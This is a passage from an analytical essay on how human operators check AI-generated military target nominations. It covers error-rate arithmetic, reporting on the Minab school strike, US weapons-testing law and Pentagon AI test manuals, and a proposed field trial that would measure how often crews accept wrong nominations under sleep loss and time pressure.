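The effect on errors follows from the signal detection model used earlier for the police officers. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. The operator's impression of a target averages 0 for wrong nominations and 2 for right ones, with a standard deviation of 1.

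| Harm of a wrong strike compared with a missed target | Certainty required | Wrong nominations accepted (of 100) | Right nominations refused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times as great | 90% | 16 | 143 |
| Three times as great | 75% | 33 | 55 |
| Equal | 50% | 54 | 16 |

The number of wrong acceptances more than triples from the top row to the bottom, even though the evidence and the operator's skill are the same in every row.

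Permissive rules lower $C$, because operators learn from them that a mistaken strike or a civilian death matters less than before. Fear for one's own side raises $B$. The campaign against Iran killed 14 American service members and injured about 300, according to the Senate hearing's opening statements. An operator who refuses to strike a suspected missile launcher may picture the base its missile could hit. If this makes a missed target seem three times as harmful, the required certainty falls from 90% to 75%, and the number of wrong acceptances doubles.

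A quota, by contrast, fixes the number of approvals regardless of the evidence. Suppose a unit must approve 880 of its 1,000 nominations. If 100 nominations are wrong, it approves about 33 of them, much as in the middle row. If the software gets worse and 200 are wrong, operators who noticed and still required 75% certainty would approve only about 740 nominations, 39 of them wrong. To fill the quota, they would have to approve 99 wrong ones in total.

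None of the accounts cited here documents a formal quota in Gaza or Iran. But measuring a unit by decisions per hour, as XVIII Airborne Corps did in its exercises, can create the same pressure, and so can a public goal for output. A former Israeli chief of staff boasted that new tools could supply at least 100 targets a day, twice as many as intelligence units used to find in a year, according to the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*. An analyst who rejected most of those targets would discredit that claim.

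A commander's expectations may also matter without any written order. Shortly after the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" and said they interfered with winning (WYSU, 2026). He had earlier made deep cuts to the Pentagon office that works to prevent accidental strikes on civilians. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that the office's staff fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025. At the Senate hearing in May, Senator Mark Kelly said he understood that CENTCOM's own civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one (Senator Kelly's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*).

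An operator who hears a remark like Hegseth's may expect more trouble for refusing a strike than for approving one, and has fewer specialists to ask for support. The remark did not itself change any rule, and there is no public evidence that it changed an operator's decision. Outsiders cannot compare it with the orders to execute the operation. Senator Jack Reed complained at the same hearing that the committee had not seen them.

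An organisation can also change who does the checking. According to Ynet's summary of the Post investigation, Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, dismissed officers who criticised its adoption of AI. The people most likely to refuse a nomination may therefore have left before the war.

Experiments on individuals miss these effects because everyone gets the same instructions. Researchers vary the advice or the picture, so they learn how people respond to those changes at only one threshold. Testing soldiers instead of students, as the Israeli replica study did, does not solve this. Comparing operators within a single real unit would not reveal the pressure either, because a permissive order lowers everyone's threshold and may leave the differences between them unchanged.

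### The evidence on the Minab school

The strike on the school in Minab took place on 28 February, the first day of the campaign. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The New York Times (2026) made the preliminary findings about the outdated record public on 11 March, citing unnamed officials and others familiar with the findings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story in which an American official and a person familiar with the targeting anonymously gave a similar account.

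Later reports moved the blame further from whoever approved the strike. In July, three sources told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In another CNN story, carried by KEYT, an official said that an independent inquiry had given CENTCOM its findings in April. The official said their release was delayed because failures that went back years and involved several layers needed further investigation.

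*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributed the harsher verdict in its title to the Pentagon's investigation. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so its wording needs confirmation from the investigation itself. The anonymous American accounts agree with one another about the old data, but some may come from the same few people.

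If the reports about the warnings are right, someone accepted a lower standard of evidence to save time or effort. Rechecking 1,000 old entries at an hour each would take five people working around the clock more than eight days. Commanders without that much time could have postponed the doubtful targets, assigned more staff or struck on the basis of old records.

Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* notes that AI's part in the strike remains unconfirmed. CENTCOM used AI in the campaign, and a Tomahawk hit the school, but neither fact shows that software chose the target. An analyst may have put the building on a list years before, and software may have moved it up the list or played no part. Software could also have contributed indirectly, by producing so many other targets that nobody had time to recheck this one.

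The military may not be able to answer such questions even for its own strikes. When asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without that information, nobody can compare the error rate of software nominations with that of human analysts' nominations.

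### Does faster software leave more time to think?

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission's official hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. The commission also entered Abraham's article in the record. This makes the article easier for Congress to cite, but its sources remain anonymous.

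Critics argue that haste turns human review into a formality. Just Security warns that operators who defer to AI may lose the expertise and confidence to question it. Shoker and Dorsey add that large numbers of targets leave little room for careful review, and that people are more likely to defer to software because it seems authoritative.

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes supporters' argument that faster tools will relieve operators and improve their picture of the battlefield. A former Israeli officer said image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes, according to The Jerusalem Post. An analyst could spend the time saved on cases the software handles poorly.

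Whether the analyst gets to do so depends on the commander. Suppose the invented team receives 1,000 nominations a day, of which 900 are easy and take six minutes each. That leaves 18 minutes for each of the 100 hard ones. New software halves the time for an easy case:

| | Nominations per day | Minutes per easy case | Minutes left per hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 1,000 | 6 | 18 |
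| Same tempo | 1,000 | 3 | 45 |
| Tempo up by 60% | 1,600 | 3 | 18 |
| Tempo doubled | 2,000 | 3 | 9 |

The supporters are right if the tempo stays the same, because hard cases then get two and a half times as much attention as they did without the software. But if the commander raises the tempo by more than 60%, hard cases get less attention than they did without it.

In Gaza, the military seems to have used at least some of the time AI saved to carry out more strikes. Two people familiar with the intelligence work told the Post that AI had allowed the military to keep up a relentless pace of bombing. Three sources also said that Unit 8200 had recruited more Arabic speakers since October 2023, including some to evaluate and criticise the AI systems. This suggests that the unit saw a need for more human checking, though the published accounts do not show how many nominations the new analysts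 stopped.

The Pentagon has claimed that new tools, including one built for Maven, speed up work meant to protect civilians. According to the report that Shoker and Dorsey cite, the tools cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise, which would reduce an hour's work to less than two minutes. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that speed does not imply accuracy. Still, busy staff are more likely to do a check that takes two minutes than one that takes an hour.

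Shereshevsky doubts that deference to machines is the main danger, because scholars have mostly assumed it rather than demonstrated it. He worries more about correct target nominations. The laws of war permit an army to attack lawful targets but do not oblige it to attack them all, and armies used to leave many alone because they could not find or reach them. Software that finds them removes this limit, so destruction could grow even if operators never made a mistake. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies without such software would have bombed less.

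## What law and official test policy require

American law requires a major weapon programme to complete an operational test before the Pentagon buys the weapon in quantity. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 139* defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users", so an experiment on students at their computers would not qualify.

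The definition is loose. "Typical military users" describes the people who will use the equipment in combat. The law doesn't expressly require test participants to be typical, though testers would probably learn little about ordinary crews from an exceptional one. It also doesn't define "realistic", so a test agency that uses real terrain, a real opposing force and well-rested operators can argue that it has complied.

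### Which programmes need an operational test

The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until the test is complete. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. Afterwards the director reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law does not require a favourable report, so the Pentagon can go ahead with a weapon that did badly. It can also use the weapon in combat before the report exists, but the director must then deliver one as soon as practicable. Programmes count as major mainly because of their expected cost, but the director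 can designate others.

The law does not accept an assessment based "exclusively" on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents. This makes sense, especially for human checks, because a simulated operator makes mistakes only at the rate its builders chose. The Air Force's DASH events put real crews into simulated battles, so they would probably not satisfy the law on their own. However, an agency may add any amount of simulation to a small field test.

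The manufacturer's employees may not help run an operational test, except in roles they would also have in combat. The programmers who sat beside crews at DASH would therefore have been a problem in such a test. The exception could be broad for targeting software, because its makers may well support deployed units.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) extends operational testing to purchases made through any of the Pentagon's standard routes. Tests must include "trained operators" in representative conditions, with extreme environments, realistic threats and scenarios based on how the force plans to fight. Planners could read the wording on extreme conditions as covering crews at the end of a night shift, or as covering only heat, dust and jamming. Trained operators may also differ from typical users. A crew that has spent three weeks with the maker's instructors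 is trained, but the typical user may have had two days.

### What Manual 5000.101 asks testers to measure

The Pentagon's most specific rules for operational tests of AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. Its provisions on human-machine integration require testers to evaluate, among other things, whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, whether they have confidence in it, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

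The requirement on unexpected behaviour comes closest to a measure of automation bias. A test agency could meet it by hiding wrong nominations among right ones and counting how many the operators accept. It could also use a questionnaire, because the manual prescribes no method and sets no limit on errors. The requirement on confidence could even reward uncritical trust, because it covers only whether operators have confidence in the software, and operators who believe everything it proposes would meet it.

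In the manual, "workload" means "how much work the system can handle", not the demand on a person's attention. Another provision counts the human as part of the system, so a careful tester might measure both the system's capacity and the demand on its operators. But a tester could still report that the software handles 1,000 nominations an hour and leave out the demand on the five people checking them.

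Tests must also involve "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators". The manual gives no examples, but reaction times, eye movements and heart rates would presumably qualify. The stated purpose is to inform the system's development, and such data are useful for that. They may show a designer, for example, that one display tires people faster than another. But taking these measurements does not make a comfortable test room more like a headquarters under attack, and the manual does not require testers to assess operators in any particular physical or mental state.

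It contains no rules on how to choose operators, how long they should have been awake or how fast nominations should arrive. Its rules on choosing data are much stricter:

| | Data used to test the software | People who operate it |
|---|---|---|
| Must represent real use | yes | no rule beyond "trained operators" in the instruction |
| Must include cases unlike those seen in development | yes | no rule |
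| Must stay hidden from the developer before the test | yes, for the independent test set | no rule |
| Suggested measure of how well the sample matches real use | yes | none |

This imbalance is understandable, since computer scientists have standard ways to check a dataset and know that a badly chosen one inflates a model's score. A badly chosen crew can also inflate the whole system's score. Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations and 90% are right. Operators would accept eight of the 100 wrong ones at the West Point cadets' estimated rate of about 8%, and 18 at the matched civilians' rate of 18%. Neither rate would carry over to a real unit, but the example shows how much the choice of people can matter. The manual requires test plans to include measures such as the share of nominations that are right, but doesn't mention how often operators accept wrong ones.

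The rules on simulation have a similar gap. Testers must check how faithfully a simulation represents the system's performance and its environment, but no rule requires them to check whether it puts realistic pressure on participants.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as pictures of launchers. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, though the Pentagon promises to update it once test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers software that draws a yellow box around a vehicle, but not Claude, which US Central Command reportedly used to help identify targets in Iran. Instruction 5000.98 still requires generative AI to be tested, but testers lack specific guidance from the manual. This matters because a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong target nomination, which an operator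 may find harder to dismiss than a wrong label. Despite excluding generative AI, the manual requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which it defines as a fault of "generated content".

### Directive 3000.09 and the guidebooks

A separate directive, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), governs autonomy in weapons. It replaced the first version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates to November 2012, and covers both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous functions. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and that they go through realistic testing. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

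"Appropriate" judgment is difficult to test. A trial could measure how many wrong nominations an operator's judgment stops, but someone would still have to decide how many is enough.

It is also debatable whether the directive applies to software that only ranks targets on a laptop. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, its makers could no longer argue that the directive's rules on testing and human judgment apply only to the missile.

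On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year to keep pace with AI. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treated the update as still pending and asked for tighter definitions. The deadline fell in early September, so trials planned since then may come under different wording. Congress is also working on rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval in July, an early step that does not make the rules law.

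In 2025 the Pentagon also issued non-binding guidebooks on developmental testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building a system, and mainly check whether it meets its specifications. The choice of operators in these tests matters because Instruction 5000.98 encourages testers to reuse developmental data in the operational evaluation if they judge the data suitable through a formal scoring process. If the early operators were engineers or hand-picked crews, their error rates could end up in the operational evaluation unless the scoring criteria exclude them.

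### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. They must do so when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. Britain, Canada and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

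The article can make trials with operators necessary, although it mentions neither. Suppose software sometimes nominates civilians as targets, and a government lawyer concludes that the system is lawful because operators will catch those errors. The lawyer then needs evidence that operators do catch them, which tests of the software alone cannot provide. A trial with rested cadets provides some evidence, but not much if the army intends to give the system to crews who have slept four hours.

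According to the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, states should judge a weapon by its normal expected use and need not foresee every misuse. If a force plans for a tempo that leaves an exhausted analyst 20 seconds for a check, or buys the software to reach that tempo, then hurried checking is the normal use and belongs in the review, even though a government might want to class it as misuse.

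The treaty text does not specify whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon or a means of warfare. "Method" may fit better, since it can cover both the software's recommendations and the process by which people approve them. The treaty sets no acceptable error rate and does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot see what evidence the lawyers had. It is also unclear when a change requires a new review. A software update may alter the error rate, but so may an order to double the tempo, even if the software stays the same.

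### The test office since 2025

Congress created the director's office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026 by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests.

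The report's figures add up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The list of programmes under oversight shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, according to the GAO. That is about three programmes per post before the cuts and just under four in January, if the list had not changed again by then. The average probably understates the damage. The land warfare group, for example, fell from 19 posts to five. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

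The Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. The auditors agree that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. According to Senator Warren's office, the department said it based the decision on a "comprehensive internal review" but refused to release any supporting study or analysis.

In August 2026, two Democrats on the congressional armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Warren and Norcross, 2026). Their letter overstates its case in places. It says civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, although the GAO's table starts at 89, and it omits the partial recovery to 45. It also presents the warning about undocumented shortcomings as the GAO's finding, whereas the GAO's summary attributes it to the office's staff. Those staff have an interest in keeping their posts, but they are also best placed to know what they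 no longer have time to check.

The public can also now see less of the office's work. On 30 July, the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO, which still found the files at their direct addresses on 17 August. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the office now requires a Defense Department access card to view the collection. An official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

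Critics see another attempt to avoid scrutiny while the Pentagon is asking for a record budget. POGO adds that the law requires an unclassified annual report with no distribution restrictions, and requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online.

The official's worry is plausible, since software can combine details scattered across thousands of pages. But it better justifies editing future reports carefully than hiding old ones, which adversaries have had years to download and POGO has since republished. If the office also withholds future reports, outsiders will find it much harder to learn whether a test of targeting software used a typical crew or an exceptional one.

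### Software bought outside major programmes

The strictest rules may not apply to targeting software. The law was written for weapons made in growing numbers, and it restricts the move from small batches to full production. Software has no such step because copying it costs almost nothing. A force may also buy the software as a subscription or a prototype and never spend enough for it to count as a major programme. The director then does not have to approve a test plan or report to Congress, unless the director has designated the programme as major.

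One faster route is the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and equipment that the Pentagon wants within about five years. In February 2026, the director's office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to GAO slides quoted by Warren and Norcross. Staff told the GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. The GAO's published summary includes no proven case of this, and many of the other 95 or so efforts may be unrelated to targeting. The GAO still asked whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee middle-tier efforts. Warren and Norcross also cite a December 2025 GAO report, which found that policies for both major and middle-tier programmes largely omitted good practices such as involving testers early. By August, the Pentagon had not addressed any of the report's 13 recommendations.

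Software bought this way is still subject to some testing. The Department of Defense's instruction has separate sections on middle-tier, urgent and software purchases, and the department's AI manual covers the same routes. The armed services must send the director all their operational test results. But if a programme is not under the director's oversight, the service that wants the software is largely responsible for testing it, and the director has fewer people to read the results.

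Test results also apply to only one version of the software. The Department of Defense's manual requires programmes to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and directs testers to automate as much as they can. Testers can run an updated model on stored images overnight. Testing whether operators still catch the model's mistakes takes a crew away from its work for days, so a force that updates its software every few weeks will probably have current figures for the model but outdated ones for the operators.

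## How to design a field exercise that reproduces combat conditions

The Pentagon's rules call for realistic conditions and trained operators, but leave testers to decide how tired the operators should be, how fast nominations should arrive and who should take part. Several researchers and test specialists have published suggestions on these points. Each covers only part of a trial, but together they supply much of what a force would need to measure how often its crews accept wrong nominations in the field.

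### Published proposals

The West Point researchers want to test other ranks and whole teams. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues want to use harder scenes than the 20-second clips they showed to Australian cadets. They would join clips into longer sessions, with more people moving about, poorer visibility, less time to decide, and behaviour that looks suspicious but may be innocent. They would also tell participants more about the harm a mistake could do, then see whether people rely more on the AI or use it to shift the blame. These changes would bring the task closer to combat, but if an experiment made them all at once, researchers could not tell which one mattered.

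Shoker and Dorsey argue that governments should test the whole targeting system, including its operators, command structure and tempo, before deploying it. They object that AI companies mostly test their models in static settings, which reveals little about how people in a hierarchy use the models under time pressure.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, provide some evidence for testing people and software together. They simulated a drone that scans roads for mines so that a ground vehicle can choose a safe route. In some versions a human had to approve the AI's reading of the footage, and in others the AI could overrule the human when it was more confident. Changing only this division of work, and not the AI's capability, significantly changed the results. Some combinations performed outside the range between a human alone and an AI alone,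 so separate tests of the software and its operators may not predict how they perform together.

The humans in this simulation were also software. In one version, the simulated human required 20% more confidence from the AI after the vehicle hit a mine. The result shows that the division of work can matter, but real operators might react differently. Singh and Szajnfarber recommend testbeds where engineers can compare such arrangements under different conditions.

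A Pentagon guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" among the areas testers should examine early to avoid costly rework. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual accuracy.

### Choosing the crews

A force could begin by listing every crew due to deploy with the software in the next six months. The test agency would group the crews by unit and experience, then pick some from each group at random. Commanders could excuse a crew for illness or an urgent mission, but could not choose its replacement. The agency would publish how many crews dropped out and why.

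Each crew should bring its own commander, lawyer and intelligence staff, because they affect how sure an operator must be before approving a strike. A sergeant may also find it harder to refuse a target nomination in front of a familiar commander than in front of a researcher.

Crews about to deploy are busy, and they may be better prepared than the replacements who arrive six months into a war. If the force expects a long war, it should draw some crews for the exercise from units that have just received the software.

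The other crews should use the software at its normal accuracy for several weeks before the trial. Operators new to it may check everything, or may not yet know which mistakes to expect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that their short experiment could not show how early errors affect an operator's behaviour over time.

### An opponent with a reason to deceive

The trial could be part of a week-long exercise against an opposing force that is free to move, jam signals and change its methods. Exercise staff could reward the opposing commander for every decoy or civilian vehicle that a crew strikes. The commander would then look for the software's weaknesses, as a real enemy would, and might discover that the software labels a lorry covered by a tarpaulin as a launcher.

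A training range has too few vehicles to keep a targeting crew busy for a week. *Blending Live Enemies With Virtual Ones* (Hunter, 2022) describes fighter pilots who train against real and simulated opponents in the same mission. Exercise staff could similarly mix live drone footage with recorded or computer-generated scenes. Both kinds of footage need correct and incorrect target nominations, or operators may learn to assume that any nomination that looks artificial is wrong.

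### Varying sleep, tempo and orders

If the crews that sleep least also get the most nominations, nobody can tell which of the two caused their errors. The test agency therefore has to decide in advance who faces which conditions, and use chance to do so. A plan for one week might look like this:

| What varies | Easier condition | Harder condition | How chance decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 8 hours in bed | 4 hours in bed, two nights running | each crew does both, in random order |
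| Nominations per operator | 10 an hour | 30 an hour | two-hour blocks in random order |
| Evidence required by the rules of engagement | two independent sources | one source | random order of shifts |

Crews would spend the first day settling in. They would then work for two days in one sleep condition, recover for two days, and work for two days in the other. Sleep is a good stressor to vary because, as Hinde and colleagues point out, researchers can control it more easily than the physical or psychological demands of an exercise. Wrist sensors would show whether crews slept as planned.

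Nominations should arrive at a set rate, regardless of how fast the operator works, so that unchecked ones pile up when the operator slows down. At 10 an hour, an operator has six minutes for each nomination, and at 30 an hour only two. The agency should separately count the nominations left unchecked at the end of a block, since an operator can handle every nomination they reach correctly and still leave half the queue unchecked.

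The orders should come through the normal chain of command, with no hint that they are part of the test. They can change which strikes are permitted, but not the correct identification of a vehicle. If crews mistake more lorries for launchers under the looser orders, the orders have affected how they identify vehicles as well as how willing they are to strike.

### A record of what each target was

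The agency can count mistakes only if it knows what was really there. Vehicles could carry satellite trackers, and exercise staff could log the role of every person and building. Someone from neither the crew's unit nor the software company should complete the record before the operator decides. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 already requires independent test data for the software, and the same principle would suit the record of targets.

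An operator's confidence cannot replace this record. The Australian cadets remained overwhelmingly confident even when they made the wrong decision, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

The wrong nominations should include several kinds of mistake:

- a lorry that the software has labelled as a launcher
- a clinic that an old database entry still lists as a headquarters
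- a real launcher that the current rules do not allow the crew to strike
- a decoy placed by the opposing force

The footage should also contain launchers and civilians that the software has not marked. Otherwise the trial would not detect operators who look only at what the software has marked. Recordings of the screens and the crew's conversations would help show whether an operator overlooked the evidence, misread it or deferred to a colleague.

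How many nominations should be wrong is a difficult choice. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest software that is right 80% of the time, which produces many mistakes to study but may keep operators unusually alert. The table shows how long an operator handling 20 nominations an hour would need to meet 30 wrong ones:

| Share of nominations that are wrong | Nominations needed | Hours of work |
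|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 300 | 15 |
| 2% | 1,500 | 75 |

A trial in which 10% of nominations are wrong fits into two eight-hour days. If the real software is wrong only 2% of the time, this trial may underestimate how often operators let a mistake through. The agency could check by having some crews work with a 2% error rate, though each crew would see only about six wrong nominations in two days.

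### Checking that the stress is real

Uhl, Jaspers and Fankhänel (2026) explain in *Calibrating Stress As A Physiology-Driven Approach to VR Training* that stress depends on how people judge a situation and their ability to cope with it. A participant who finds a scenario predictable or without consequences may stay calm despite loud explosions and a crowded screen. People also react differently to the same scenario, and how hard they find the work may not match how their bodies respond.

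Uhl and colleagues want designers of virtual-reality training to plan the sources of stress and measure their effect. They propose basing a scenario's stressors on real operations, recording heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, and displaying the data in a form instructors can understand. They aim for a level of stress that helps trainees learn, but a targeting trial needs the level that crews feel in operations, even if it hinders learning.

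To find that level, a force would have to take the same measurements from crews on real operations. It could then set a standard before the exercise, for instance that operators' heart rates rise at least as far above resting as they do on a busy operational shift. Without that comparison, a high heart rate shows only that the exercise was more stimulating than rest.

Heart rate also rises with heat, caffeine and walking, so the comparison should use readings from operators who are seated and at similar temperatures. Even a perfect match would not prove that the trial was realistic, because one operator's heart rate may rise from fear of missing a launcher and another's from fear of killing a family, and these fears could push their decisions in opposite directions. The measurements are better at showing that a trial was unrealistic. If heart rate, skin conductance and reported workload all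 resemble those of routine office work, the organisers cannot claim to have reproduced the pressure of combat.

When the agency calculates the effect of sleep or tempo, it should still compare operators by the conditions it assigned them. Comparing stressed operators with calm ones could mislead, because struggling with the task may itself cause stress.

### How many operators the trial needs

A force might want to show that its crews accept fewer than 1% of wrong nominations. If the true rate were exactly 1% and each decision were independent, the chance that crews would reject all of $n$ wrong nominations would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 299. An exercise in which crews reject all of about 300 wrong nominations would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

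Decisions by the same person are not independent, however. A careless operator will tend to make several mistakes and a careful one none, so 30 decisions by one operator reveal less about the force than one decision by each of 30 operators. Statisticians usually correct for this by multiplying the number of decisions by:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of decisions per operator, and $\rho$ is the correlation between decisions by the same operator. With 30 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The trial then needs 300 × 3.9 = 1,170 decisions from 39 operators.

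The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a small pilot trial should replace it with an estimate. It makes a large difference:

| Correlation between one operator's decisions | Decisions needed | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 735 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1,170 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 2,910 | 97 |

Making each operator work longer helps surprisingly little. With 60 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the trial would still need 35 operators.

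The multiplier is only a rough guide when errors are so rare. If 9% of operators accepted 11% of wrong nominations and the others never made a mistake, the average error rate would be about 1% and the correlation about 0.1. Then 33 operators would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Members of a crew may also influence one another. If decisions by different members of a four-person crew correlate at 0.05, the multiplier rises to 3.9 + 3 × 30 × 0.05 = 8.4, and the trial needs 84 operators, or 21 crews. If the whole crew makes each decision together, the agency has to count crews instead of individuals.

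All of these figures count only decisions on wrong nominations. With one wrong nomination in ten, 1,170 such decisions require 11,700 nominations in total.

Good crews could easily fail this test. A crew that accepts only 0.5% of wrong nominations, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 300 independent decisions without an error. West Point cadets accepted about 8% in a quiet experiment, so crews may not yet be able to meet a 1% limit.

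It may be more useful to ask how much worse crews become under pressure. The number of independent decisions needed in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, with an 80% chance of success, is roughly:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.05\times0.95+0.10\times0.90]}{(0.10-0.05)^2}\approx 430$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. After the same correction for repeated decisions, each group needs about 1,680 decisions, or 56 operators. Two separate groups, one rested and one short of sleep, would need 112 operators.

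The weekly plan needs fewer decisions because each operator is compared with themselves across both sleep conditions. If short sleep raised everyone's error rate by the same amount, about 390 decisions in each condition would be enough, which is 13 operators with 30 wrong nominations each. But sleep loss affects some people much more than others, and 13 people would represent an army poorly. The 39 operators from the earlier calculation would be a safer minimum.

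### Cost, consent and secrecy

Thirty-nine operators are few compared with the thousands of troops at Fort Irwin in 2026, and the Army already had assessors there. Adding a trial to such an exercise would cost far less than staging a separate exercise. The main new expenses would be trackers, role-players and staff to maintain the record of targets.

The trial would also conflict with the exercise's training purpose. A brigade commander wants crews to practise with their brigade, and may resent a test agency that lets half of them sleep and keeps the others awake. Hinde and colleagues report that training goals often limit researchers to observation. A senior officer would therefore have to give the agency authority over the crews' sleep and the queue of target nominations before the exercise begins.

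Sleep loss is dangerous near vehicles and live weapons. Tired participants should not drive or handle ammunition, and approvals in the trial should go to exercise staff, never directly to a loaded weapon. A doctor should be able to withdraw anyone at any time.

Consent is more complicated in an army than at a university because a soldier may hear a superior's request as an order. Someone outside the chain of command should ask for consent, and commanders should not learn who refused. Soldiers who decline could do other work during the exercise so their absence attracts less attention.

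Refusals can bias a random sample. If a fifth of the chosen operators decline and the rest accept 8% of wrong nominations, the rate for all the chosen operators lies between 6.4% and 26.4%, depending on how the missing fifth would have performed. Records of rank, experience and training scores can show whether those who refused differed from those who took part, but the force should publish the refusal rate either way.

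The trial needs much less deception than Larsen's Norwegian experiment, in which cadets did not know they were aiming at live people. The agency can tell operators that some nominations will be wrong without saying which. Operators in combat also know that the software makes mistakes, so the warning does little to reduce realism.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with outside scrutiny. If a report revealed that crews often mistake a certain decoy for a launcher, an enemy would know what to build. The force could keep those details secret and still publish how it chose the crews, how many refused, how long they slept and how often they accepted wrong nominations in each condition. Even an overall error rate might encourage an enemy to use more decoys, though any competent enemy will try them anyway. Shoker and Dorsey want independent overseers who can examine how people and machines work together.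 Overseers with security clearance could also check the details the force withholds.

### Operators who know that nobody will die

A crew will know it is on an exercise, even if the consent form or a secret order tries to hide this. Operators may be more careful than in combat because researchers are watching, or less careful because a mistake won't kill anyone. It is not clear which effect is stronger, so the agency cannot correct the error rate just by adding a few points.

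Long shifts may make operators less likely to stay on their best behavior, since keeping that up for a week is tiring. The test nominations should also look like the exercise's ordinary work, so that operators do not know which decisions are being evaluated.

Getting participants to care about their mistakes is harder. Putting individual scores in personnel files would give operators a reason to care, but they might refuse every doubtful nomination to protect their careers. It might be better for the crew's own commander to question some approvals and refusals after each shift, as could happen on operations. The commander should not yet know the right answers, or the crew would learn from the questions which nominations were traps.

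Danger is the hardest combat condition to reproduce in a trial. A rocket alarm can send a crew to a shelter while target nominations accumulate, which reproduces the interruption and the rush afterwards. The first alarm may startle people, but by the fourth they will know that no rocket is coming.

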